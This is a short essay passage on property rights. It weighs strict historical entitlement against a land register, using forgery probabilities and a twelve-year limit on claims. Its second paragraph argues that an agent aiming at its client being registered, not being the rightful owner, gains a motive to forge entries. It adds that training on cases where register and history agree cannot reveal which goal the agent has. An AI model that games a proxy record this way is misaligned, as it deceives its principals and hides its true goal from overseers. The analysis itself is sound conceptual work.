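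Following history strictly also has drawbacks. Suppose that 1% of transfers are forgeries, independently of one another, and that one forgery invalidates every later sale. The probability that the registered owner is the rightful owner is then 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 after ten transfers, but only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 after a hundred. Ankum, in a thesis on Nozick, quotes Nahshon Perez's objection that strict adherence to Nozick's principles would leave "virtually no secured cases of ownership". A time limit on claims would help. If the registered owner became the rightful one after twelve years without a dispute, and houses changed hands less often than that, only the latest transfer could be in doubt, and the probability would return to 0.99. However, a thief who escaped notice for twelve years would keep the house.

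Following the register is simpler, but it gives an agent a reason to falsify entries. The agent can use the register without that risk by treating it as evidence of ownership. An agent that wants its client to *be* the owner gains nothing by forging an entry, since it would know that the entry was false and that ownership had not changed, whereas an agent that wants its client to be *registered* as the owner succeeds as soon as the entry is made. The two may behave identically until one of them gets the chance to forge an entry, so a designer who trains a system on cases where the register and history agree can't tell from its behaviour which one she has built.
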